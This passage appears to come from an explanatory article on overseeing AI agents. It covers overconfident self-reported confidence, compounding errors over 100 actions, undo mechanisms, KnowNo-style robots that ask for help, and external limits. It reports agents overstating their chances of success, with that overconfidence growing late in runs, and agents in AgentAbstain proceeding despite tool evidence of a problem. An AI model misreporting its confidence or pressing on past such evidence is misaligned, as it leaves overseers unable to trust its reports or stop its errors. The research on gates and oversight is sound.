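| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Recalibration could lower the average scores, but a gate also needs to score good work higher than bad. Given one correct and one incorrect change, the reviewers scored the correct one higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before scoring reduced Claude's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24 and GPT's from 0.42 to 0.30. The instruction lowered GPT's scores for good and bad code by about the same amount, so it didn't help GPT tell them apart. It lowered Claude's scores more for bad code, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

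Later tests on other models also found overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before starting command-line tasks. On the harder of two benchmarks, the predictions exceeded the true rate by 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), five models stated an average confidence between 0.83 and 0.95, which was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. For all five, the best-tuned version of a rule to override low-confidence decisions changed nothing. Signals from the state of the workflow, which resemble the fixed triggers of See & Spray Select's fallback mode, helped more.

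An agent's stated confidence is sometimes useful. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found it useful for ranking cases, although it needs recalibrating before anyone reads it as a probability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent during training when its confidence matched the outcome. The agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. A system could use such a signal to send hard tasks to a person at the start, but a gate couldn't use it to decide which deletion to stop. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a simple separate model to features of the whole run, and report better calibration than earlier methods on eight benchmarks.

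A score can be useless even when its calibration error is low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose forecasts of success tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Recalibration changed almost every forecast to about 0.11, the average success rate across the moments checked. The calibration error fell below 0.001, but the score no longer distinguished good runs from bad ones at all.

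These studies also measure whether a task or decision turns out right, not whether an action does lasting harm. Most failed code changes, for example, are easy to discard. To set a threshold for deletions, an engineer needs to know how often deletions with a given score destroy something valuable, which none of these studies measures.

### One mistake in a hundred actions

If each of an agent's actions has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 actions is

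1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

The same arithmetic applies to a laser that hits a lettuce with one shot in 100. But the grower loses one 50-cent lettuce per 100 shots on average, and the other 99 shots are still useful. If an agent's later actions build on its earlier ones, a single error can spoil the whole task, so the important figure is the 37 percent chance that all 100 actions are right. For a 95 percent chance of completing 100 actions without an error, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 2,000.

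Real errors are often linked, which changes the result in two ways. For two actions that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and have a correlation of ρ, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

When p₁ and p₂ are both 0.99, raising the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.5 lowers the chance of at least one error from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, so fewer runs go wrong. But it raises the chance that both actions go wrong from 0.01 to about 0.5 percent, so the runs that go wrong do more damage on average.

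Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has 50 steps to do a chore. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the steps' success rates predicted that 14 percent of the Qwen3.5-9B runs that lasted all 50 steps would be free of errors, but 27 percent were. The 63 percent figure for 100 actions may therefore be too pessimistic, but it doesn't measure how bad the runs with errors get.

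In ALFWorld the first error tended to come early, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. At that step, each model's stated confidence in the action averaged more than 84 percent. Of the runs with an error, about six in ten later returned to the state before it, but no more than one in ten succeeded. By the paper's figures, about 78 percent of Qwen's runs without an error succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures after an error to the steps the agent used on repairs. Hard chores probably also cause both errors and failures, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

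The agents' forecasts shifted towards overconfidence as a run went on, when a supervisor would most need a warning. Qwen underestimated its chances of success by 12 percentage points at the start of a run and overestimated them by 42 at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same drift on short research questions, although few of its runs lasted long enough to measure it well. When a moment from a successful ALFWorld run was paired with one from a failed run, Qwen's forecast was higher for the successful run 53 percent of the time. A formula that used only the number of steps taken so far ranked the successful run higher 76 percent of the time. A step counter that stops a long run and calls a person may therefore be more useful than asking the agent for a forecast, at least on tasks like these, where failing runs tend to run long.

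Agents are also harder to test because each step depends on the result of the one before. A cat trap in photo-only mode can record its decision and wait for the next animal. If an agent only proposes its first action, it has no result to respond to, so testers can't see what it would have done next. The closest equivalent is to let the agent act freely in a copy of the real system, which protects the real data but takes more work to build.

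### Making an agent's actions reversible

A burnt seedling can't be restored, but a software company can build in ways to undo or cancel some of an AI agent's actions. It can keep deleted files recoverable for a month, save a snapshot of a database before each change, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. Among the machines, the mosquito line's release tube comes closest to providing this kind of safeguard.

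Such remedies can greatly reduce the chance of a permanent error. Suppose a system takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1 percent chance of error. The chance of at least one permanent error is about 63 percent if no errors can be undone, but about 5 percent if people can undo 95 of every 100 errors.

Reversibility also lowers the confidence threshold for acting. Suppose deleting an unneeded file saves one dollar and deleting a needed one costs 10,000 dollars. The cost formula gives a threshold of 10,000 / 10,001, or 0.9999, and no agent's stated confidence could support a threshold that high. If somebody can restore the file for five dollars, the threshold falls to 5 / 6, or 0.83. But a recovery period helps only if someone notices the loss in time. If one wrong deletion in 100 goes unnoticed until the period ends, the average cost of a wrong deletion is about 105 dollars and the threshold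 rises to 0.99.

Designers also have to confirm that the remedy exists before the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi's program moves a file edit to a lower-risk class only after the system confirms that it has saved the old version. In their recorded runs, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified for the lower-risk class, and a simulated restore worked for all 15. Designers also have to keep the saved copy where the agent can't delete it.

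Undoing one bad action may not be enough if later work depends on it. Zhai and colleagues wrote a program for users who change their instructions partway through a job. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and has no exact inverse, reverses or compensates for that action and every later one, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent discarded roughly a fifteenth as many finished steps. The same method could repair an agent's own error, but somebody would first have to find where the run went wrong.

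### Robots that ask for help

Robots directed by language models fall between weeders and software agents. They take instructions in ordinary words and plan several steps, as software agents do, but like weeders they choose among a few physical actions and can break things. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to decide when such a robot should consult a person, for example when it is told to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

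1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The program presents the options to the model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability it gives each letter.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

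The fifth option partly addresses the problem of an open list, because it lets the robot reject all of its own suggestions. The threshold comes from 400 example tasks with known answers, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label.

A guarantee for each step would give little assurance about a long task. Ren and colleagues therefore give each example task a single score, the lowest probability that the model gave the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task scores 0.4. If 75 percent of tasks score at or above the threshold, the right option stays under consideration at every step of those tasks, and the robot either takes it or offers it to a person who picks it. The robot then makes every choice correctly in at least 75 percent of tasks, however strongly its errors at different steps are linked.

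| Task | Target | Completed with KnowNo | Runs in which KnowNo asked for help | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table (several steps) | 75% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Clearing up in an office kitchen (one step) | 85% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The kitchen robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time but fell short of its target success rate because it sometimes failed to carry the plan out. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and Ren and colleagues state that it assumes the robot can execute any plan and the person always answers correctly. The robot also needed a lot of help. The guarantee still held with a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, because the robot compensated for the worse scores by asking for help more often.

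Sample size is a further obstacle for irreversible actions. Ren and colleagues want 99 percent confidence that the threshold is strict enough. With 400 examples, the lowest failure limit they can support is about 1.1 percent, the value of p at which (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.01. That is about one failed task in 90, which is acceptable when a robot sorts sweets but not when each failure could erase a company's records.

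### What changed after KnowNo

Later researchers tried to reduce needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the model consult worked examples of similar tasks before it scores the options. With the same 85 percent target, KnowNo asked for help on 51 percent of tasks that had only one sensible reading, and the new method on 6 percent. When the model instead named the acceptable options directly, without conformal prediction, it asked on none of these tasks and included the right option in 96.5 percent of all tasks, compared with 87.5 percent with conformal prediction. Conformal prediction made decisions worse in that test, but without it a user cannot set the error rate in advance. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model itself to ask less often and then applies conformal prediction.

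*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot predicts the results of several possible movements, and a second model checks them against the instruction. If one result fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks what the person meant. If none fits, it asks the person to take over and learns from the correction. A software agent could use the same distinction, since a user's answers can clarify an ambiguous request but don't help much if the agent lacks the skill to carry it out.

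New surroundings remain a weakness. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, applied a similar method to simulated robots that follow directions through buildings. Calibrating on individual steps usually fell short of the coverage target. Giving each whole route one score kept the average share of fully covered routes within 0.2 percentage points of the target, as long as the new routes resembled those used for calibration. The share dropped in buildings the robots hadn't seen. An office agent whose user brings a new kind of job every week would face this kind of shift constantly.

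### How much of each view survives

The threshold formula works for any action with two possible errors, but engineers can't assign a single level of harm to each tool's errors, since the same command may delete a temporary file or a customer database. The score should come from a source that engineers have tested against real outcomes, not from the agent's own statement. This approach is most practical where an undo function has already lowered the threshold enough for a rough score to meet it.

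KnowNo shows that abstention can work when the agent chooses from a short list and its tasks resemble the calibration sample. For open-ended work, fixed triggers, such as a disagreement between two records or a failed required check, are a better basis for stopping than the agent's confidence. Such triggers would have helped in *AgentAbstain*. In 74 percent of the failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent went ahead even though a tool had already returned evidence of the problem.

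**Limits from outside.** Most of the case for outside limits carries over to AI agents, since a narrow access token or a cap on payments doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. The weakness carries over too, because a simple rule can't distinguish a contract that should go to a client from one that shouldn't. Like a map of sown seeds, a list of approved recipients protects against some errors, but it doesn't check what is being sent.

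Human review often suits AI agents better than these machines, because a database deletion, unlike a laser shot, can usually wait for a person to approve it. If only two of an agent's 100 actions are irreversible, a person can review those two and rely on snapshots to undo the rest. The reviewer could also choose between options, as KnowNo's users do. This may take more thought than clicking "approve", but nobody has shown that it does, and a reviewer who rarely sees a bad option could still learn to pick the first one.
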